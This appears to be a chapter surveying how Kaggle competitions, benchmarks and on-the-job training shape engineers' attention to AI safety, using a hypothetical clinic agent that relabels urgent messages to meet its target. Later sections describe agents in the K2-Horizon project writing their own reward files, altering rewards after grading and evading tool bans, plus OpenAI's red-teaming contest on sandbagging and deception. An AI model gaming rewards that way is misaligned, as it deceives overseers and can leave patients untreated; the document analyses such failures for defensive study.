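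The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Ren and colleagues distrust about half of the safety scores they examined, and Raji and her colleagues don't want to abolish measurement. Environmental science already has a reasonable compromise. Hardy and colleagues describe how environmental scientists use benchmarks for chemicals in water to rule out negligible risks and flag the others for investigation, but don't base the final decision on the benchmark alone. The product teams they interviewed do something similar when they hold back a model because of a bad score but require more than a good score to release one. It is harder to see how a conference could adopt this practice, because showing only that a model did well enough to deserve a closer look is not much of a result.

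The two sides disagree about what researchers do after a benchmark draws them into safety work. They may start with a jailbreak leaderboard, get interested in why models misbehave, and move on to failures that no benchmark measures, or they may keep working on the leaderboard. The rise in safety papers after 2022 doesn't settle the question, because ChatGPT's release at the end of that year would have attracted people to the subject anyway. A better test would be to follow researchers whose first safety paper reported a score on an existing benchmark, and count how many published within five years on a failure that no benchmark covered when they began.

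## What competitions reward: evidence from Kaggle

Engineers can learn from leaderboards without writing research papers. Many compete on Kaggle, a website where organisations post machine learning problems and anyone can try to solve them. Kaggle publishes a lot of data about what its users do, so researchers can check which failures people guard against when a score decides who wins.

### How a competition works

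Suppose the clinic hosts a competition to sort its messages. It chooses the data and the metric before the contest opens. Competitors get the 40,000 labelled training messages, plus the 10,000 test messages without their labels. Kaggle secretly divides the test messages into a public part and a private part, say 3,000 and 7,000. Whenever a team submits predictions for all 10,000, Kaggle scores both parts but posts only the public score, on the public leaderboard. After the deadline it reveals the private scores, which decide the winners, and a team that has led for a month can drop hundreds of places.

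Few competitors win any money. The 28 contests examined in *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) had on average about 1,745 players and fewer than three cash prizes, worth about $26,000 in all. Medals are easier to get. In a contest with 2,000 teams, Kaggle gives gold to the top 14, silver to the rest of the top 100 and bronze to the rest of the top 200. Medals count towards titles such as Expert and Grandmaster, which some employers value. According to VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the software company H2O.ai advertised on its website that it employed Grandmasters. So a competitor has several reasons to care about her rank even if the clinic never uses her model.

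### Fifteen years of records

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) uses the site's public data to describe its first 15 years. Kaggle reached a million registered users in June 2017, 4.2 million in March 2020 and 13.3 million in May 2023. By mid-2025 it had hosted about 10,000 competitions. Many users come for reasons other than competing. About 30,000 people signed up on one day in March 2025, when Google launched a short course on generative AI.

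Kaggle competitors have changed their tools quickly, but their discussions have changed less. Around 2015 to 2017 they favoured XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and from 2018 they moved towards neural networks. Bönisch and Losaria ran a topic model on forum discussions from 418 competitions with prizes of at least $10,000. The largest topic was about leaderboards, feature engineering (turning raw data into useful inputs) and cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest). The next four were about metrics, finding teammates, optimisation and missing data, and none of the five concerned what happens when somebody uses the model.

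Kaggle's records show how competitors behave but not what they believe. A competitor who worries that hospitals will misuse triage models has little reason to say so in a thread about cross-validation, and the host had already decided to build the model when she joined. The records also can't rule out self-selection.

### Overfitting to the leaderboard

Kaggle hides the private scores because people can overfit to the public ones, even without seeing any answers. Suppose a contest asks yes-or-no questions and someone submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses. If the public part has 100 questions, the best sheet will probably get about 66% of them right, but only about 50% on the private part. With 10,000 public questions, the best sheet would get only about 52% of them right, so luck would inflate the public score much less.

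*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) tested how much Kaggle competitors overfit to the public part of the test data. It compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If competitors were overfitting, later submissions would keep improving on the public part while stalling on the private part. The two scores stayed close in 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In the remaining contest, the host had not split the test data randomly.

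Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. They found somewhat more overfitting, but it typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though one contest had more than 35,000 submissions. Most of the few large gaps came from very small test sets. One contest had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

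Teachers also run Kaggle contests for their classes, and almost all of the large gaps came from these. Five of the 34 accuracy contests that Roelofs and colleagues list were homework assignments for one UC Berkeley course, although those five had fairly large test sets. A student whose class used a tiny test set may come away more afraid of overfitting than a professional needs to be.

Bönisch and Losaria report an average gap of 5–10% between public and private scores, which sounds worse, but they measured something different:

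average gap = average of |public score − private score| / (highest public score − lowest public score)

If public accuracy in a contest runs from 50% to 90%, a gap of 5% of that range is only two percentage points. The formula also ignores the direction of each difference, so lucky and unlucky submissions both add to the gap, whereas they cancel out in the averages Roelofs and colleagues calculated.

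A change in the world is a greater risk to competitors. In the M5 contest, they forecast daily sales at Walmart. The public leaderboard covered one period and the private leaderboard covered the next. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, so many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores. In June 2016 the expected rise didn't come, and some of the top 100 teams fell sharply in the rankings. Other teams, which had not adjusted their forecasts, rose 1,000 to 5,000 places.

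Roelofs and colleagues also suspect that changes in the data are now a more pressing problem than reusing a test. Competitors in M5 probably learned that good behaviour under one set of conditions may depend on those conditions, which is a useful lesson for safety. The clinic's booking assistant, which kept choosing the main building after a second one opened, is a similar case. But the M5 competitors learned this because the host scored them on a later month. If the host had split a single month at random, the multipliers would have kept working.

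### Leaks and a cheat

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) treats leakage as a bigger danger than overfitting. Leakage occurs when the data lets a model find the answer using information it shouldn't have. For one contest, the organisers hid artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope recordings. They processed the files in order of their labels without resetting the timestamps, so competitors could use them to tell which files contained a signal. They also computed the fake signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, which left a tiny difference that was enough to separate the two.

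In photographs used for medical contests, doctors have sometimes circled a worrying patch of skin before taking the picture. A model that relies on these circles can score well and still be useless for patients with unmarked skin.

Exploiting a leak is much like specification gaming, so an engineer who has spent years hunting for leaks may be quicker than most to ask how an agent got such a good score. But during a contest, she can also rise in the rankings by using the leak. Sculley and colleagues write that teams exploit whatever gives them an advantage, whether or not they realise it.

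Some competitors go further and cheat. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, hosted a contest to predict how quickly pets would find homes. It announced that 2,000 teams had taken part and that it would work with the winners to put their solutions to use (PetFinder.my, 2019). The first-place team had obtained some of the test answers, probably by scraping them from a website, and disguised them in its code. According to VICE, the team used only some of these answers so that its score would look realistic.

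Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had come sixth, discovered the cheat nine months after the contest while volunteering to help the site use the winning code. He calculated that without it the winning entry would have scored about 0.43 instead of 0.91 and finished about 100th. Kaggle permanently banned the Grandmaster it considered mainly responsible, who also lost his job at H2O.ai. He apologised and wrote that he had cared about "the Kaggle points" and never about the money.

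The private leaderboard exists to catch overfitting, but it could not catch a team that had the private answers, so someone had to read the code. The case also includes people who cared about more than points. PetFinder.my's *AI Taskforce* lists both Minixhofer and Marios Michailidis, a Grandmaster who once ranked first on Kaggle.

### Was it the right problem?

Sculley and colleagues think that, despite the leaks, competitions are the best way to evaluate modern AI. A language model may have been trained on the questions in any published benchmark, and every major model they tested could describe the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. They would treat a test as leaked once anyone had shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. Competitions provide a steady supply of new tasks, which many teams attempt at once, and the organisers have years of practice at catching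 cheats. Sculley and colleagues accept that other researchers can't then simply rerun an old test and trust the result. They all worked at Kaggle, so they could be expected to favour competitions, but they are frank about how often contests go wrong.

Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Host a Data Competition* that a host has to fix the metric before seeing any entries, so it can't revise the metric if the entries reveal a better one. A single score also hides that one entry may be best on some kinds of case and another on others. And if the host uses whatever data are convenient, competitors may end up solving the wrong problem.

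This nearly happened in their own contest, which was about finding radioactive material from a moving vehicle. The first version of the simulated data covered a single stretch of one street, but the host wanted methods that would work on any street in an American city. The organisers noticed the problem and had the simulation redesigned. Otherwise, competitors could have got excellent scores, even on the private leaderboard, with methods that only worked on that street.

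PetFinder.my had a similar difficulty because it wanted to help shelters write better profiles, but asked competitors to predict how quickly each pet would find a home. Minixhofer told VICE that this made the winning entries much harder to use. A model may correctly predict that an old dog will wait a long time, but the shelter can't change the dog's age.

Sculley and colleagues make a good case that competitions reliably show how well people solved the problem they were given. The host decides whether that problem is worth solving and what to do with the answer. A competitor can ask about either, but she doesn't have to, and it doesn't affect her rank.

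### Routine work and original ideas

Qiu and colleagues are also sceptical about what a high rank shows. They distinguish creative effort, which depends on a person's own expertise, from mechanistic effort, which anyone can make by following standard rules. Taking the logarithm of a variable is mechanistic. Noticing that a passenger's title, such as "Doctor", says something about age and social status is creative. In their mathematical model, a competitor's expected score is

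expected score = *v*(creative effort, ability) + *x*(mechanistic effort, quality of AI tools)

More able people get more from creative effort, but everyone gets the same from mechanistic effort, which becomes more productive as AI tools improve. Qiu and colleagues call it "performance manipulation" when a contest makes a competitor do more mechanistic work than she would do alone, but no more creative work. Their model predicts that only less able competitors will do this, and that steeper rewards for the top places will reduce it.

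To compare this with real behaviour, the researchers had a language model classify the techniques in nearly 1,500 public Kaggle scripts. The average script contained 13.19 mechanistic techniques and 0.94 creative ones. Experts used about twice as many creative techniques as other users (1.87 against 0.85), but the two groups did not clearly differ in mechanistic work once the researchers allowed for differences between contests. Experts also scored about 3.6 percentage points higher.

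These results are consistent with the model but don't show that contests cause manipulation, because there is no data on what the same people would have done without a contest. The measurements are also rough. A more advanced language model agreed with only 63% of the first model's "creative" labels. The scripts covered about 3% of entries, and people who share their code may not be typical. A lot of routine work is good engineering, so 13 standard steps for each original idea may be about right.

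The model matters more for hiring. An employer who sets a take-home coding test is running a small competition. If AI tools do the routine part well enough, everyone can get a similar score, and the test no longer distinguishes able candidates from the rest. The 28 contests took place between 2010 and 2021, before most competitors could use a capable language model, so their results can't be used to test this prediction.

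### A social harm in the metric

A host can make competitors attend to a harm by including it in the score. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, did this in 2019. It had built a model to detect toxic comments, meaning those rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the model did well on its test data and that Jigsaw had checked the labels. Users still found that it flagged harmless comments that mentioned people's identities. Most of the training comments with words for race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

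Jigsaw then hosted a Kaggle contest on "unintended bias". According to its slides for Data Council, a technical conference, it supplied two million comments, and people had marked which identities were mentioned in about 360,000 of them. More than 3,000 teams took part.

The metric was based on AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

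AUC = pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher / all pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment

Suppose a model gives two toxic comments scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each toxic comment with each harmless one gives six pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5.

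A model can have a high overall AUC while treating one group badly, so Jigsaw calculated three more AUCs for each group, which Weights & Biases' *Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* describes:

- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. It is low if the model can't tell which of those are toxic.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. It is low if the model mistakes a mention of the group for abuse.
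- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. It is low if the model misses abuse in comments about the group.

For each kind of AUC, Jigsaw combined the groups' scores using a power mean with an exponent of −5. With *N* groups whose scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, this is

*M* = ((*s*₁⁻⁵ + *s*₂⁻⁵ + … + *s*ₙ⁻⁵) / *N*)^(−1/5)

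The final score gave equal weight to four terms:

score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × *M*(subgroup) + 0.25 × *M*(BPSN) + 0.25 × *M*(BNSP)

The negative exponent makes low scores count for more. Suppose there are three groups, with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70. Raised to the power −5, these become about 1.29, 1.29 and 5.95, which average 2.84. Raising 2.84 to the power −1/5 gives about 0.81, whereas the ordinary average is 0.87. A team that wants to improve now has a good reason to start with the neglected group:

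| Scores for three groups | Ordinary average | Power mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.867 | 0.811 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.70 | 0.887 | 0.819 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.76 | 0.887 | 0.856 |

Adding 0.03 to each of the two good scores raises the ordinary average as much as adding 0.06 to the bad one. But improving the bad score raises the power mean about six times as much.

A team that neglected one group would have dropped many places. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) lists scores of 0.947 for fourth place, 0.936 for 628th and 0.911 for 2,111th. If one of the three power means fell from 0.95 to 0.81, the final score would fall by a quarter of that difference, or about 0.035. The fourth-placed team would then score about 0.912 and rank somewhere near 2,100th. The real contest had nine groups, so one bad score would have lowered the power mean less, but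 a similar calculation still puts the team at around 1,700th.

This is the same idea as weighting grave errors in the example of the clinic's two models, and it shows that competitions can reward more than accuracy. But users had to discover the harm before Jigsaw could put it in a formula. A group missing from Jigsaw's list had no effect on the three bias terms, and the contest didn't cover what a website should do with a flagged comment. The winners used BERT, a leading language model of the time, so part of their success may have come from modeling language better in general, not from any special attention to bias. The standings don't show whether competitors later looked for bias in models that weren't scored for it.

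### Prizes for finding misbehaviour

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a red-teaming contest on Kaggle to find alignment failures in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had just released for anyone to download. It offered $500,000 in prizes for flaws that nobody had reported, and each team could submit up to five findings.

OpenAI's suggested topics included reward hacking, deception, hidden motives, sabotage, tool misuse and data leaks. It also asked about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Another topic was faults in a model's written reasoning, such as reasoning that doesn't match what the model does.

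No formula could rank such findings, so OpenAI appointed expert judges from its own staff and other AI laboratories. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the finding was new, whether others could reproduce it, and how much they learned from the team's method. Unlike ordinary contests, this one rewarded novelty, so a team could do well by finding a problem the host hadn't thought of. But the judges had to read the entries, which is much slower than computing an AUC, and two sensible judges may disagree about how severe a flaw is.

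The contest shows that competitors will work on alignment when there is a prize for it, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice an alignment failure without a prize. OpenAI told them which kinds of failure to look for and gave them a finished model to examine. An engineer building an agent for the clinic has no such list, and her manager may have asked her only to reduce the number of unanswered messages. The prize may also have attracted people who already cared about alignment, so it would be useful to know how many competitors had previously entered only ordinary contests.

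### Kaggle as practice for AI agents

AI systems now practise on Kaggle's old competitions too. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that each competition comes with a task description, data, a metric and a submission format, so a program can run the task and grade the result. The MLE-bench benchmark uses 75 of these competitions to test how well agents do machine learning engineering.

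Developers also use competitions to train agents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how one agent turns an old competition into a task, holding back some of the labelled data as a private test. A second agent inspects the data, writes code, trains a model and submits its predictions. A program scores each attempt and keeps the best valid one. Before the next attempt, the program gives the agent its previous score and indicates whether higher or lower is better. The developers also estimate what score would have earned a medal. They then train their models on records of the second agent's work.

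*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) also describes training an agent on finished competitions, using new splits of the public data. For *MLExpert* (2026), people reviewed the converted tasks and removed any with unresolved problems in the labels or scoring. This review is sensible quality control, but it doesn't check whether anyone should want the resulting model.

An agent trained this way practices the student's routine of trying something, looking at the score and trying again. This should make it a better engineer, and the developers of K2-Horizon tested their models' safety separately. But an agent may also learn to raise its score by cheating. The developers found this risk in another part of their project, which used science problems instead of Kaggle competitions. At first the agents had enough control over the computer to write their own reward file in advance, or to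 leave a program running that changed the reward after grading. Some tasks forbade certain tools but didn't check whether agents used them, and agents found ways around the ban.

The developers responded by restricting the agents' permissions and making the graders stricter, and later audits no longer found tampering. Kaggle's organisers have similarly learned to close one leak after another. To find out whether competition tasks in particular encourage this behaviour, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on Kaggle tasks and the other on the same amount of engineering work judged by people who read it. They could then give both copies a task with a badly written objective, such as the clinic's target of zero unanswered urgent messages, and count how often each relabels the messages.

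## Learning on the job: studies inside companies

An engineer at a company may have to help choose the metric for her model, whereas a Kaggle competitor gets hers from the host. She learns how to choose one from colleagues, company guides and the results of her first few projects. Researchers have mostly studied this learning through interviews. Their studies concern responsible AI and everyday engineering, so applying them to alignment always requires a further inference. But many of them record both what engineers had learned and what their employers rewarded, which helps separate the effects of training from those of incentives.

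### Google's advice to new engineers

Google publishes some of the advice it gives its own engineers. Its *Guides* cover text classification, data analysis, tuning deep learning models and designing AI products. They also include *Rules of Machine Learning*, a list of 43 rules for people who have taken a machine learning class or built a model. Zinkevich tells these readers that most of the problems they will face are engineering problems.

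The early rules range from when to use machine learning at all to how to choose an objective, and several warn about faults in the system that feeds data to a model. A team at Google Plus, Google's former social network, copied a system that ranked fresh posts and threw away old ones, then used it in a part of the site where people still wanted old posts. At Google Play, the app store, a table of data once went six months without an update. Nothing obviously broke, because models adjust to stale data and get worse slowly, but refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%. Zinkevich recommends checking a model on held-out data before releasing it and looking through the data by hand from time to time. His general advice is to add a metric to track any problem the team notices.

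He is more careful about objectives. A metric, in his terms, is any number the system reports, while an objective is the number the algorithm is set to optimise. He says the objective is only a proxy for what the team wants, that team members often disagree about what that is, and that there may be no "true" objective. He advises engineers to start with something they can observe directly, such as whether a user clicked a link, rather than have the model infer whether the user is happy. They needn't agonise over the choice, because most metrics rise together early in a project. But if the objective keeps improving and the team still doesn't want to launch, it may be time to change the objective.

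An engineer who absorbs this learns that a score can rise while the product gets worse, which is the main idea behind specification gaming. But the remedy depends on someone noticing the problem before launch, and adding metrics won't always help. The clinic's agent changes the labels on urgent messages, so any new metric the team calculates from those labels will look fine too.

### Learning about responsible AI

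Advice like Zinkevich's is for building products. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) studied how people learn about the harm products can do. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, they interviewed 16 people who worked on AI products and 24 who had created training for them. The interviewees came from 16 organisations, mostly technology companies.

Few participants had learned about ethics in computer science courses. Some employers required training in responsible AI, but many participants had taught themselves from company libraries, books, research papers and social media. One product manager first thought about the subject during artists' protests against Lensa, an app that makes portraits, because a relative was among the critics. Newcomers had more trouble searching for material because they might not know which terms to use. One educator recalled that their company had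 used "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI" at different times. None of those terms would obviously lead to material on reward hacking.

Much of the training taught people to calculate things, such as how well a model performs for different groups. One common measure is the true positive rate, which for the clinic would be

true positive rate = urgent messages marked urgent / all urgent messages

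Suppose 20 of the clinic's 400 urgent test messages come from people writing in a second language. The model catches 14 of those 20 (70%) and 361 of the other 380 (95%). A training exercise can automatically check whether a learner calculated those two rates correctly, but it can't easily check whether she asked the patients what would help them. One educator said that technical skills were easier to assess.

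Educators also chose computation because they thought it would appeal to engineers. One had learners reproduce a paper on removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. This educator worried that learners would conclude that linear algebra could solve gender bias, but thought they probably wouldn't care about the subject at all without the exercise. Anyone designing a reward hacking exercise for engineers would face much the same choice.

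Other training taught procedures, such as how to use a fairness toolkit or get through the company's review. One educator compared this to a daily team meeting where the aim is just to hold the meeting. At another company, employees knew there were AI principles but couldn't name any of them.

Many educators would have preferred small classes with a live instructor, especially for questions without a right answer. Their employers wanted training that large numbers of people could finish quickly, and some educators lost their jobs or moved to other teams. Learners were in a hurry too. One educator described people who knew they had to pass a review and wanted someone to tell them what to do. The employers' priorities therefore affected both the content of the training and what people did with it afterwards, which makes the effects of training and incentives harder to separate.

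The participants probably knew more about responsible AI than most engineers do, because Madaio and colleagues recruited practitioners who already had some experience of it. Of the 40 participants, 35 were in the United States. The researchers all worked, or had worked, at a large technology company.

Two of them continued this research in *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio, 2025), which describes workshops with 21 educators from industry. Colleagues learned from one another when they thought through a product's possible effects and tried to work out what the company's principles meant in practice. Existing training did little to support this. The result agrees with the earlier interviews, but it isn't fully independent of them because two researchers worked on both.

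Case studies are one way to bring more discussion into training. *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that New York University researchers developed with Meta for its staff. Participants found the workshops engaging, and reported that they understood responsible AI better and felt more motivated to apply it. People often feel that way after a good workshop, so a more convincing test would be to count how many raised a concern about a product in the next six months, compared with colleagues still waiting for a place.

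### Clean data in class, dusty lenses at work

Engineers learn more from their ordinary work than from workshops, if only because they spend far more time on it. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. All of them used AI where mistakes could seriously hurt people, such as in cancer diagnosis, lending or road safety. The researchers asked about "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes more problems later.

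Of the 53 practitioners, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, wind and rain shifted traffic cameras slightly, and the model stopped detecting violations. Models for spotting eye disease that were trained on spotless images failed when there was dust on the lens. A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but the patrollers disputed the predictions, and the data turned out to be missing most of the attacks. Following the model could have moved patrols away from places that needed them. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

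The practitioners' education had prepared them badly for this. Their courses used small, clean datasets, including some from Kaggle, but 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch at work. An American professor said that computer scientists never get training in data collection. Employers and the wider field also rewarded work on models more than work on data. Papers about models led to jobs, while improvements in data were hard to track. Clients expected impressive performance, so some practitioners tuned their models to look good in demonstrations.

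These practitioners already knew that data mattered, and Sambasivan and colleagues describe them as deeply committed to the people their systems served. That counts against the idea that they had simply learned not to care about anything without a score. They lacked both the skills and the incentives for better data work, and it's unclear from the interviews which problem did more damage. The 92% figure also can't be applied to engineers in general, because the researchers, who all worked at Google, chose people in difficult fields and asked them about data problems.

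The same pressures could affect alignment. Checking which goal a booking assistant has learned doesn't raise a researcher's score on a leaderboard. An engineer may get no credit for it at work either, while a colleague who makes the assistant 2% faster has a result to present.

### Checking an intern's model

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to examine a model instead of only describing their past work. The participants had at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. In the invented scenario, an intern has built a model that tells blind people what kind of room they are in. He trained it on photographs from the web and has since left. Participants saw the model's accuracy, some photographs with its answers, and a confusion matrix, a table showing how often it mistakes one kind of room for another. They had to decide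 whether the model was ready to use and what to fix.

The researchers built several problems into the scenario. The web photographs were sharp pictures of stylish rooms, but blind users would take snapshots at home. Some objects also appeared in only one kind of room. If every living room in the training photographs has a television and no other room does, the model can score well by detecting televisions, but it will then label a bedroom with a television as a living room. This is similar to the booking assistant's mistake, although a model that only names rooms isn't pursuing a goal.

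Most participants looked first at the model's wrong answers. Only two mentioned natural changes in the pictures, such as darker lighting, and six worried about cases where the model would be wrong but confident. Three-quarters of those with moderate or high experience of computer vision discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewer brought it up. Some wanted to know what the model had learned, and used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect an answer. One participant stops looking at these maps once a model reaches 99.9% accuracy.

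This study separates training from incentives better than most, because the participants had no launch date and no manager waiting for the model. Even so, many overlooked faults that didn't show up as wrong answers. Some hadn't realised that a model could give right answers for bad reasons, as one would expect if their training had never covered it. Others knew about a problem but judged it unimportant. Several, for example, weren't concerned about differences between training and use because they would try to collect representative data anyway. That was a reasoned position, but the intern's data in this case plainly weren't representative.

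More experienced participants were also more sceptical of metrics. They used accuracy as a first indication, then looked at individual pictures, sometimes deciding that the label was wrong and the model was right. Work experience may broaden what people pay attention to, or people who distrust simple metrics may be more likely to stay in the field.

An interview of about an hour is a weak test of what people would do with their own product. The sample is also small. Even if Balayn and colleagues had picked their 18 participants at random, finding two who mentioned a problem would be compatible with a true share of about 1% to 35%. The uncertainty is greater because they recruited volunteers through their own contacts, professional networks and referrals.

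### "This is not part of the work"

An engineer may notice a fault and think that someone else should deal with it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who built AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. They consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always placed the responsibility outside their own team.

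Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity. Software engineers divide a large program into modules and hide each one's details, so that others can use it without understanding how it works. The clinic can add a translation module to its website without employing anyone who knows how to build one. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers come to think of responsibility the same way, as something they can divide up and hand over.

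People who made general tools said they couldn't control how others used them. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines, whose customer then turns the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the system was ultimately responsible. But people who worked closer to customers also left responsibility to others. The technical lead at a virtual reality company with military clients was relieved that program managers dealt with customers, because this let him ignore some of the social questions.

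Computer science courses teach modularity, so this looks like an effect of training. Malazita and Resetar saw something similar in a classroom, where their students used abstraction to set critical material aside. But incentives could also explain much of it. One engineer said he had no time in his week for responsible AI, and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it: "This is not part of the work". A university researcher said conference audiences wanted to see results and didn't ask what ethical steps he had taken.

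The same people saw harm clearly when they stepped outside their roles. One found it hard when friends asked whether his work helped drones kill people, because AI did have that use. Another looked through a client's videos of garment workers, who were at their machines from six in the morning until nine at night. She may have been the only person at her company who had watched them. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the system would report a worker taking a break as someone doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

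Handing over responsibility could be a serious problem for alignment. The clinic's agent might combine one company's language model, another's messaging software and a target that the manager wrote. The agent games the target because of how these three fit together, and each party could reasonably expect one of the others to check for that. But a company whose model lies about what it has done would find it harder to blame another module. Widder and Nafus didn't ask about either situation. One of the two researchers worked at Intel, and 26 of their 27 participants were men.

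### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Some companies employ people to make sure that somebody takes responsibility. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom were mainly concerned with AI ethics. The interviewees generally found engineers and product managers friendly. One said that "no one was antagonistic", but that teams had a product to launch.

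Company leaders set launch dates, partly to impress investors, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. By then, any serious change would mean a delay. Teams also had targets such as revenue or monthly users. Dave, who worked on user safety, thought that if a chief executive made fairness one of the company's main metrics, it would "have just changed everything". James, an intern, had to look for proof that harm from a platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down, but never found it.

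Frequent reorganisations also made ethics work harder. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Ethics workers had little formal authority and relied on knowing the right people, so a reorganisation could undo a year of persuasion.

When ethics workers showed engineers a toolkit for measuring fairness, some engineers asked what threshold they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%. This could be a habit from years of assignments with a pass mark, but it is also a sensible question for anyone with a deadline who needs to know when to stop.

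An interview may not reveal what someone has noticed. Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. Siva may not have seen the problem, may have disagreed with the critics, or may not have wanted to discuss it with a researcher.

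Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) found the same approach among 26 people who worked on AI ethics in the United States. They could get changes made by appealing to product quality or regulation, but concerns that fitted neither tended not to be acted on. Anyone would call an agent that hides urgent messages a bad product, so an engineer could raise that failure successfully. She would have more trouble raising concerns about a model that has passed every test but might behave differently once it is in use, because delaying its release wouldn't visibly improve the product.

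Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and at most about one in six took part. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have had more to complain about, and people who feared for their jobs may have stayed away. The descriptions of engineers in these interviews also come mostly from ethics workers, so the studies by Balayn, Sambasivan, and Widder and Nafus are better evidence of how engineers themselves think.

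Several researchers in this field work for technology companies. That probably helps them find participants and understand the work, but it could also make them reluctant to embarrass an employer. Their findings are unflattering to the industry, so any reluctance has had limited effect on what they publish.

### Two methods from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear power plants have methods for finding dangers that haven't yet caused an accident. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people from six companies whether two of these methods would help them manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning.

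Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of everything a system has to do. For each item, the team writes down how it could go wrong, what would happen, why it might happen and how anyone would find out. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Failures with the highest numbers get attention first. (Rismani and colleagues' summary gives the highest detection score to the failures that are easiest to detect. The usual practice is the reverse, since otherwise an obvious fault would take priority over an equally serious hidden one.) With some invented scores, the clinic's agent might produce this table:

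| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels urgent messages as routine | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| Misreads an urgent message full of typing errors | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Replies slowly to a routine message | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| Recommends a fatal dose of a drug | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

Relabelling ranks first even though it is unlikely, because it is serious and hard to detect. A test score would not reflect it until it happened. But FMEA can rank only failures that someone has listed, and multiplying the scores can give silly results, such as ranking a fatal dose below a slow reply here. A sensible team would therefore also look at severity separately.

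System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. It has four steps:

1. Decide what losses to prevent. For the clinic, the main one is a patient going without urgent treatment.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback comes back. The manager controls the agent by giving it a target, and the feedback is the number of unanswered urgent messages.
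3. Consider how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when it is dangerous, take it too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

An engineer who draws the clinic's diagram may notice at the second step that the manager judges the agent by a count the agent can lower by changing labels. This makes the target unsafe even though no part of the system has broken. The clinic could stop the agent from editing labels, or have a nurse check a sample of them. Rismani and colleagues didn't apply STPA to misaligned agents, but the method seems well suited to this kind of specification gaming. It would help less with a model whose learned goal nobody can see, because the engineer wouldn't know what to draw.

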